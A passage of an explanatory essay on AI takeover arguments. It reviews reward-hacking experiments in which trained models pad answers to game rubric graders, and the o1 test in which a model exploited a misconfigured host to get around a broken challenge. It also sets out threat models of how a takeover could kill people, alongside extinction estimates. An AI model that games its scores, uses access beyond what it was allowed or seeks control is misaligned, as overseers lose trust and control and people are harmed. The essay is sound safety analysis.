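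The simulation version has further weaknesses, several of which Matolcsi lists himself. An AI might imagine so many possible simulators, with such different wishes, that it ignored all of them. It might also refuse to give up a planet for a reward it couldn't observe. Even an AI that accepted the whole argument might kill a great many people while taking power, because a better chance of success would be worth more to it than the planets the simulators would withhold as a penalty for the deaths.

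### Telling the AI directly

Matolcsi says his main reason for publishing was to give a future AI evidence that some humans would really keep their side of the bargain. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) is addressed to machines, above all unfriendly ones, and offers them reasons why exterminating humanity is not in their interest. An AI can learn from such a message about a bargain it had overlooked, but one capable of taking over would probably think of the main arguments on its own, and would know that the humans making them had a strong motive to exaggerate.

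*A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) proposes instilling the belief in advance. Its "Simulation Theology" is a worldview for AI systems, based on findings from forensic psychology that psychopathic people behave less antisocially if they believe that someone is always watching and that punishment is certain. Matolcsi's bargain is meant to remain convincing when the AI examines it, because somebody would actually run the simulations and deliver the promised reward. A belief that developers had merely trained into an AI would restrain it only until it found good reason to think that nobody was watching.

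## Do today's AI systems behave like the optimiser in the argument?

The arguments so far describe an optimiser that nobody has built. It sacrifices whatever its goal leaves out, never has enough of what it pursues, and takes anything that would help. A real system could do one of these things without the others, so evidence of one is not evidence of the rest.

### Does pushing a proxy harder damage what it leaves out?

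Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People can't read millions of answers, so the score often comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score is a proxy for what people want, and the theorems about proxy goals suggest that optimising it too strongly could harm things people value that the score leaves out.

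In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used GPT-3 models at OpenAI to test what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect proxy for human judgement. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score, which they treated as the true one, rose at first and then fell.

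The simplest method they tested generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the distance that this moves the model from its original behaviour, where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true score then follows

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from tests with n up to 1,000, then checked it in a new test with n up to 60,000. By Yudkowsky's measure, picking the best of 60,000 answers is about 16 bits of optimisation.

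Simple random errors in the reward model would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves, raising the proxy score would always raise true quality on average, though by less than the rise in the proxy score. This is what happens in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9. Gao and colleagues noted that their falling curves don't match this prediction.

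The pattern also appears when developers train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted this kind of training.

How far optimisation can usefully go depends on how much information people have supplied. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the stand-in for people. In their mathematical model, the true gain can't exceed

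σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the permitted departure from the original model (the d² of the earlier formula), M is the number of comparisons in the training data, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true quality. Once K exceeds the other term, more optimisation can't raise the limit, and more data raises it very slowly. With p = 1, increasing the comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million raises the limit from 5.2σ to 5.6σ. A curve of this form accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the paper's experiments.

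The formula limits how much optimisation can help but doesn't predict how much harm it does, so the true score could level off without collapsing. In a similar model by Marklund and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues mention, an agent that optimises over a large space of outcomes very probably does catastrophically badly. Which model applies to a powerful system depends on what its errors are like.

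### Better scores and worse answers

For open-ended questions, developers now often use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a language model check which criteria each answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions. They then had three much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) re-mark its answers.

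When the grader in training was weak, the model earned more and more marks it didn't deserve. In the medical training, all three stronger models rejected 39 per cent of the newly earned marks early on and 65 per cent by the end. With a better grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

A better grader didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics themselves left things out. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9 per cent rewarded them for being correct or for avoiding faults. When the three models compared medical answers from before and after training with the better grader, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts if they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. Their ratings on a seven-point scale show what changed:

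| Quality of the answers | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

Training improved what the rubric counted and made the other qualities worse, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts. Their theorem describes a complete loss of whatever the proxy neglects, but most ratings of these other qualities fell by about one point.

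In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the decline during training. Every 20 steps, they scored answers with both the grader used in training and a stronger one. On medical questions, an eight-billion-parameter model improved on both scores until about step 240, when the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2 per cent. That score then fell while the training grader's rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Randomly dropping about half of the grading criteria at each step, so that none was a fixed target, reduced this fall to 16.4 points.

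All these studies use one model's judgement as the truth about another model's answers. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this by choosing a task in which a program can compute the truth. A four-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. The program checked whether the explanation cited the features that really decided the case. Before this training, the model scored 0.731. Arunkumar and colleagues then trained it on the exact score and on several flawed versions, including these:

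| What the training score rewarded | True score at the end |
|---|---|
| Exactly the right reasons | 0.871 (average of two runs) |
| Enough reasons to settle the decision, with no penalty for irrelevant ones | 0.667 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.714 |
| The right reasons, but with some similar features lumped together | 0.844 and 0.806 (two runs) |

Of the four scores, the one that did not penalise irrelevant reasons did the most damage. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered, and its training score rose to 0.940 while its true score fell. In all ten further runs, the model performed worse with this flaw than with exact training, clearly so in seven, but the size of the harm varied too much to give a reliable figure.

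The other two flaws did little or no harm. Lumping similar features together hardly changed which explanations scored best. The score for the right decision reached its maximum almost at once, and the model then learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. This score was rather like a goal that the system can fully satisfy. So a flawed proxy does not always cause damage, at least under this much optimisation. It is most dangerous when it rewards something useless that the model can easily do more of.

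It is unclear whether the damage grows as models become more capable. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which more capable models and stronger optimisation could widen the gap between the proxy and the intended score. But Gao and colleagues found almost the same gap for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues saw undeserved marks grow by similar amounts in models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. In Yang and colleagues' runs without dropout, the largest of three models had the smallest gap. All these models are small compared with the leading systems.

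The experiments support the claim that optimising an incomplete score can damage things the score doesn't measure. The worst results were padded and less accurate answers, so the experiments don't show how much damage a far stronger system would do. They also don't show that a trained model has the score as its goal. A model that writes long answers because a rubric rewarded them has acquired a habit, and nothing in these studies suggests that it would gather resources to write longer ones.

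The researchers could also see when to stop, because they had a better judge than the one used in training. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that partly substitutes for a better judge. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to certain answers with and without the rubric. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 training steps of the point where true quality was highest. Nobody knows whether it would work for a system whose answers people and other models could no longer assess.

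### Do systems pursue one goal without limit?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models would stop once they had enough, in tasks that required it. The study used four simple text simulations and two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model went through each simulation ten times, with 100 steps per run.

Both models mostly succeeded at keeping a single level near its target, but when they had to manage two levels, they sometimes pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept increasing its additions by five units at a time and finished almost 11,000 units above a target of 100.

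In another simulation, the model divided ten units per step between two totals, and each extra unit was worth less as its total grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first total from step 11 on and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. By then, a unit added to the second total would have been worth about seven times as much as one added to the first. Explicitly telling the models to balance the totals helped, but some runs still failed.

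These failures differ in an important respect from those of a runaway optimiser, though Pihlakas and Kuriakose think they systematically resemble them. Near the end of the 11,000-unit run, each large addition earned about 320 points while the excess brought a penalty of more than 100,000, so the model was not maximising its total reward. An agent maximising that one level, whatever the penalty, would have had no reason to build up in steps of five, since the rules set no upper limit on additions.

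One of the explanations Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest fits better: the model was continuing the pattern of its own earlier actions. This would also account for a run in which GPT-4o mini, harvesting a renewable resource, repeated the sequence two, three, four for dozens of steps. It took too little even when the stock was full, whereas a system maximising food would have taken more.

The study gives no overall failure rates. The two researchers found the patterns by reading the logs, and in many runs the models behaved sensibly for tens of steps or for the whole simulation. The results do show that a model can understand a limited goal, keep to it for a while and then overshoot. Limits on a goal would protect people only if a powerful system respected them for a very long time. But overshooting out of habit is different from searching for new ways to get more, and tests of two small models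 can't show which a far stronger system would do.

### Are the errors systematic or random?

The optimiser in the argument pursues the same wrong goal every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study partly from Anthropic, measured how much of current models' error is consistent in this way. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

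error = bias² + variance.

A model's error can be split into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, for a model that always picks the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose errors are entirely inconsistent.

The tasks included software repairs and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Even on the same question, longer attempts had more incoherent errors than shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate.

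Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest questions, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a mathematical optimiser one step at a time. Larger models had much less bias but only somewhat less variance, which suggests that they learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

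Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are evidence against treating today's models as maximisers, but they are less reassuring about a single disastrous run. Suppose a system does what people want in 99 runs out of 100 and seizes control in the other. If we count seizing control as an error of 1 and everything else as 0, the average error is 0.01. Bias² is then 0.0001 and variance is 0.0099, so the error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) is 99 per cent, even if the system pursued control single-mindedly in the run where it seized it.

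This also helps reconcile the study with *BioBlue*, in which Pihlakas and Kuriakose saw failures begin at different steps and sometimes involve different objectives. The model might push one number upwards for dozens of steps within a run, but much of that error would count as variance in a comparison between runs.

Incoherence could also decrease. Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. If variance made up 80 per cent of the error, averaging 16 answers would reduce its share to 20 per cent. Hägele and colleagues found the expected fall in variance when they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini. They point out that a system can't do this with actions it can't undo, but they expect other kinds of error correction to have a similar effect. So incoherence in today's models doesn't show that later ones will be incoherent.

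Their tasks also had scores that matched what people wanted. Where the scores don't match, they worry that the difference between the specified goal and the intended one would become the main source of error, because greater capability would remove the other errors. The rubric experiments had this kind of mismatch, and the models did change steadily in the wrong direction.

### Do systems use resources that nobody gave them?

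Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses a small example of a system using something its developers had not meant to make available. In 2024, OpenAI was testing whether o1, an early reasoning model, could break into computers. The model had to retrieve hidden text from a target machine, but a fault in the test set-up stopped the target from starting. The model found that another fault gave it access to the system running the test, and used this access to start a new copy of the target and obtain the text directly. According to OpenAI's report on the model, the company's infrastructure remained secure because its security did not depend on the barriers around the test machines.

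Yudkowsky attributes the behaviour to o1's training, which rewarded chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. This taught o1 to notice mistakes, go back and look for another approach, and the same habits got it past a broken test. He accepts that OpenAI might be able to train a version that worked hard on straightforward problems and never did anything strange. But he expects such training to work only on problems similar to those it covered, and only until the model was clever enough to reflect on what its developers had done to it.

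The incident is a modest example of what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. As far as anyone knows, o1 used the system running the test only because doing so helped with its task. However, the task was to break into a computer, so using an unexpected weakness was close to what the testers had asked for. The incident would be stronger evidence if o1 had been clearly told to leave that system alone and had used it anyway.

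Persisting at a task is also different from having a goal that covers all matter. In OpenAI's account, the episode ends when the model reads the text, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maker would keep gathering resources to become more certain it had succeeded. The incident therefore supports the claim that training can produce systems that get round obstacles, but it doesn't support premise 3, that more resources always serve the goal better.

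This result doesn't refute premise 3 either. The model had a short task and few resources within reach, so its stopping is weak evidence about what a much stronger system with a lasting goal would do. Yudkowsky similarly argues that we can't infer that unambitious people would turn down control of the world, since nobody has ever offered it to them. For the same reason, we can't infer that they would accept it. To find out how current AI systems behave, researchers would need to test many models with useful resources within reach, clear rules about which resources they may use, and enough time after the task is finished to see whether they keep acquiring more.

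## If such a system took control, how likely is human extinction?

An AI takeover could kill people in ways other than taking the matter and energy they need. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano accepted that an AI with no concern for people might kill them incidentally for their resources, but he thought three other causes were more likely: conflict between powerful AIs, killing by weaker systems during a takeover, and an AI's preferences about something other than resources. Any estimate of the chance of extinction therefore has to combine several causes, some of which become less likely as the AI grows stronger.

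### Causes of death other than the use of resources

The struggle for control is most dangerous to people when the AI is only slightly more capable than its human opponents. They might sabotage it, fire missiles at it or build a competing AI, and killing most of them would simplify the rest of its plan. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, expects more deaths if AI is less powerful. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people before one succeeds, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely that at least one would gain from mass deaths.

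Greenblatt and several commenters on the forum version of his notes disagreed about how much killing a takeover would require. He compared an AI takeover with human coups, which usually kill a small fraction of the population. Mass killing provokes stronger resistance, so an AI that is steadily gaining power may do better to wait, and it may want human allies in the meantime. Critics replied that coup leaders want people to rule over and a world to trade with, whereas an AI may need neither.

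The critics are right that an AI might lack those reasons for restraint. But a weak AI would still need people to run power stations and repair its computers, so it would have to keep some of them alive until robots could replace them. Once it had enough robots, it might be strong enough to win without killing everyone.

An AI could also kill people after it had won, to prevent them from building a rival. Soares thinks that taking people apart sounds much easier than building a monitoring system that would work while clever people tried to evade it. The researcher Carl Shulman replied in a comment on Soares's post that a powerful AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, using little energy compared with human bodies. The guards would be copies of machines the AI already had everywhere else. If each person had three guards running on 20 watts each, about what a human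 brain uses, guarding eight billion people would take 480 gigawatts, or about a thousandth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

An indifferent AI would still kill people if that were even slightly easier than guarding them. Shulman's reply matters for an AI that has some reason to keep people alive, because it implies that the danger from humans adds very little to what the AI loses by sparing them. The reply also applies only to a strong AI, since one still fighting for control couldn't guard everybody.

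A strong AI could still have hostile preferences, and an AI would need enough power to act on them. This danger therefore grows with the AI's strength, as does the danger from industrial expansion.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt estimates that if a takeover happened, the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. He counts it as extinction if the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. Averaged over the possible outcomes of a takeover, he expects about 50 per cent of the people now living to die. He calls his notes speculative and "pretty low-effort", but he explains his reasoning in enough detail for readers to check it.

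He starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive. This includes slight concern of its own and rewards it might expect from others, such as aliens. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, for example because the AI is impatient or is racing against other AIs. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is therefore

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

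or about 70 per cent.

He also gives a 30 per cent chance that the motive is much stronger, enough for the AI to devote more than a thousandth of its resources to it. Such a motive would probably overcome the obstacles, so he reduces the chance of failure from 20 to 15 per cent, and the result rises to 72 per cent. The result rises a little further because some AIs might not want to expand their industry quickly. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

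Greenblatt doesn't explain how he separated his 15 and 25 per cent estimates, but a simple account would fit them. On this account, the AI has no motive to spare people in 15 per cent of cases, and everyone dies, as he says would happen by default. In about another 13 per cent, the AI has a motive to spare people but it fails to prevent many deaths, though some people survive. His 25 per cent is slightly below the 28 per cent total because some AIs would not expand quickly.

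The other causes add less to the chance of extinction:

| Cause | When the danger is greatest | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | The AI holds effectively all power | 15% |
| Killing to gain or keep control | The AI is weak, or its control is incomplete | 5%, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction |
| Hostile preferences | The AI is strong enough to act on them | 4% |

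If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to extinction is

1 − (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96) ≈ 0.22,

which Greenblatt rounds up to about 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. This adds about 26 percentage points to the expected deaths and brings the total to about 50 per cent.

### How much depends on the motive to spare people

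One reader of the notes accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that the AI would have any motive to spare people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. That estimate included about 1 percentage point for the AI acquiring a suitable preference in training, and most of the rest was for trade with aliens.

Let c be the probability that the AI has such a motive. If everyone dies whenever it has none, and Greenblatt's other figures stay the same, then

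P(extinction) = 1 − (c × 0.95 × 0.96) ≈ 1 − 0.91c.

| Probability of a motive, c | Extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 70% |
| 10% | 91% | 94% |

Lowering c alone from 85 to 10 per cent makes extinction very likely instead of unlikely. The result for 10 per cent is sensitive to the assumption that everyone dies if the AI has no motive to spare them. In Greenblatt's figures, people lack adequate protection from industrial expansion in 28 per cent of cases, and just over half of these (about 15 per cent of all cases) end in extinction. If the same proportion held with c at 10 per cent, the total chance of extinction would be about 54 per cent, still more than twice his estimate.

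Greenblatt's estimates have also changed. In a comment on Soares's 2023 post, he gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI which took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two in three chance that it would then kill everyone. Together, these make extinction about 33 per cent likely. He later revised the first figure to 20 per cent, which put extinction at 20 per cent at most. After publishing his 2025 notes, he became more pessimistic again and put the chance of something like extinction from industrial expansion at perhaps 25 per cent. With his other figures unchanged, the total would be about 32 per cent.

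In the same comment, he gave a 35 per cent chance that an AI would care enough about humans to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping them alive. He gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would give it enough reason to do so, provided it took such trade into account and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent, close to his original 85. But he agreed that they are related, since both depend on how common kindness is among powerful minds. The combined chance should therefore be lower, especially as the 75 per cent applies only if both conditions on trade are met.

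### How other estimates compare

Some published figures assume that a takeover has happened, while others include the chance that it never does. They also measure different outcomes.

| Person | What the figure measures | Assumes a takeover? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Chance that billions die | Yes | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Chance of extinction | Yes | About 25% |
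| Greenblatt, 2025 | Expected share of people who die | Yes | About 50% |
| John Clark Levin | Expected share of people who die | Yes | About 89% |
| John Clark Levin | Chance of extinction, or of a tiny captive remnant | No | 29% |
| Soares, 2025 | Chance of extinction if current trends continue | No | At least 95% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Chance of extinction within ten years | No | Over 10% |

Christiano and Greenblatt both give a probability of 50 per cent, but for different outcomes. A 50 per cent chance that billions die could mean far fewer expected deaths than half of humanity, because one or two billion deaths would count.

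Soares gave his figure to *The Times*, according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025). If AI can cause extinction only by taking over, then

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover).

Neither factor can be greater than 1, so each must be at least 95 per cent. Yudkowsky has expressed similar near-certainty. Soares and Greenblatt both define death broadly, so Soares's definition explains little of the gap between Greenblatt's estimate and the other two. The three disagree mainly about how likely an AI is to have a reason to spare real people.

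Hubinger's figure, from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), is consistent with Greenblatt's. If the chance of a takeover within ten years is 40 per cent, and the chance that a takeover leads to extinction in the same period is 25 per cent, the overall chance of extinction in that period is 10 per cent.

John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt on LessWrong, expects either very few deaths or nearly total extinction. He gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 per cent of people, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent, and a 29 per cent chance of extinction or a tiny remnant kept in something like a zoo. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids also tend to hold up until they are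 overwhelmed, and then deaths rise very quickly.

Levin compares an AI takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers. He acknowledges that the comparison is loose, but it gives a reason to doubt that a hostile superintelligence would kill only part of humanity. He also doubts that a rogue AI would measure its losses in galaxies, because today's systems often defy people when they have lapsed into a confused or malicious persona.

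His figure of 89 per cent seems to depend on which cases he counts as takeovers. Counting only the 37 per cent of cases in which more than 1 per cent of people die, and assuming that half of humanity dies in the intermediate cases, gives the same figure ((29 + 4)/37 ≈ 0.89). This leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone, which Greenblatt considers possible. If these made up another 10 per cent of all cases, the expected share of people who die after a takeover would fall to about 70 per cent.

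None of these estimates comes from a record of past events or a tested model. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of AI doom at 10 to 20 per cent, but in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* he says that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". The estimates are most useful for showing which assumptions people disagree about.

### Could an AI physically kill everyone?

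In 2025, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led it, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. The researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it.

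Vermeer's team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because even the whole world's arsenal would probably leave survivors. They could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species, so an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

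The strongest evidence against the RAND team's hypothesis was that powerful industrial greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. But according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing this.

Vermeer's team concluded that in all three scenarios an AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating after its human maintainers had died. Vermeer adds that none of the three could happen by accident. Some other routes to extinction could be unintended. An AI that already controlled the world could, for example, overheat the Earth with the waste heat of its industry.

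The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to these three methods. It also argues that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. Once in control, an AI could kill everyone by any method, over any length of time.

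This is a good reply to the claim that extinction would be too difficult, since RAND mostly considered an AI acting against a society that could still resist. But the example of Rotterdam also supports Greenblatt's view that an AI could take control without killing most people. Whether extinction followed would then depend on the AI's goals. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that evidence for one step towards extinction doesn't automatically support later steps. An argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. They don't estimate the probability of extinction.

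### Does the difference between extinction and loss of control matter?

Greenblatt doesn't think people should act very differently if the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10 per cent instead of 90. Christiano and Levin take similar views. If a takeover is 20 per cent likely, the overall chance of extinction is 5 per cent when a takeover has a 25 per cent chance of causing it, and 18 per cent when that chance is 90 per cent. Either figure would justify a very large effort to prevent a takeover, and people would lose control of their future even if they survived.

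This reasoning works for efforts to prevent takeover, but some measures affect how many people die without affecting who ends up in control. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting powerful greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. Greenblatt notes that measures which don't prevent takeover in the long run could still reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts. A government needs some idea of how people would die to decide how much to spend on these measures.

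The estimate also matters when weighing the danger of AI against its benefits. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people value those benefits highly and he regards extinction as highly uncertain. Someone who expected AI to cure many diseases might accept a 5 per cent risk of extinction but not an 18 per cent one.

Shulman commented to Soares that it would be deceptive to say people will almost certainly die if that is false. The claim is very useful for persuading people who care less than Soares does about the long-term future of the universe, and Shulman thought this was a reason to check it as carefully as an inconvenient one. He compared it with climate change, where missing an emissions target may be very harmful, but activists should not say that it will soon kill everyone.

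Soares agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be confined to the Solar System with primitive technology. But he thought that outcome unlikely and said he meant death in the ordinary sense. He also doubted that most people, on reflection, care mainly about themselves and those close to them. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky write that present lives and the long-term future both matter, and that holding back from superintelligence is the best way to protect them. That may be right, but it doesn't answer Shulman, because a policy can be good even when a claim made in support of it is exaggerated.

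The dispute reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios reported that his post drew more than 110 million views. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Many people saw this statement as a public-relations blunder or an attempt to market AI through fear.

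Much of the confusion comes from the word "doom". Axios notes that some people use it to mean extinction and others to mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. One reader of Soares's post had assumed that nearly everyone in the field expected unaligned AI to kill everybody, and was surprised that many commenters did not. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the three outcomes and ask for evidence for each. With this approach, someone could warn that AI might permanently take control without having to show that it would kill everyone.
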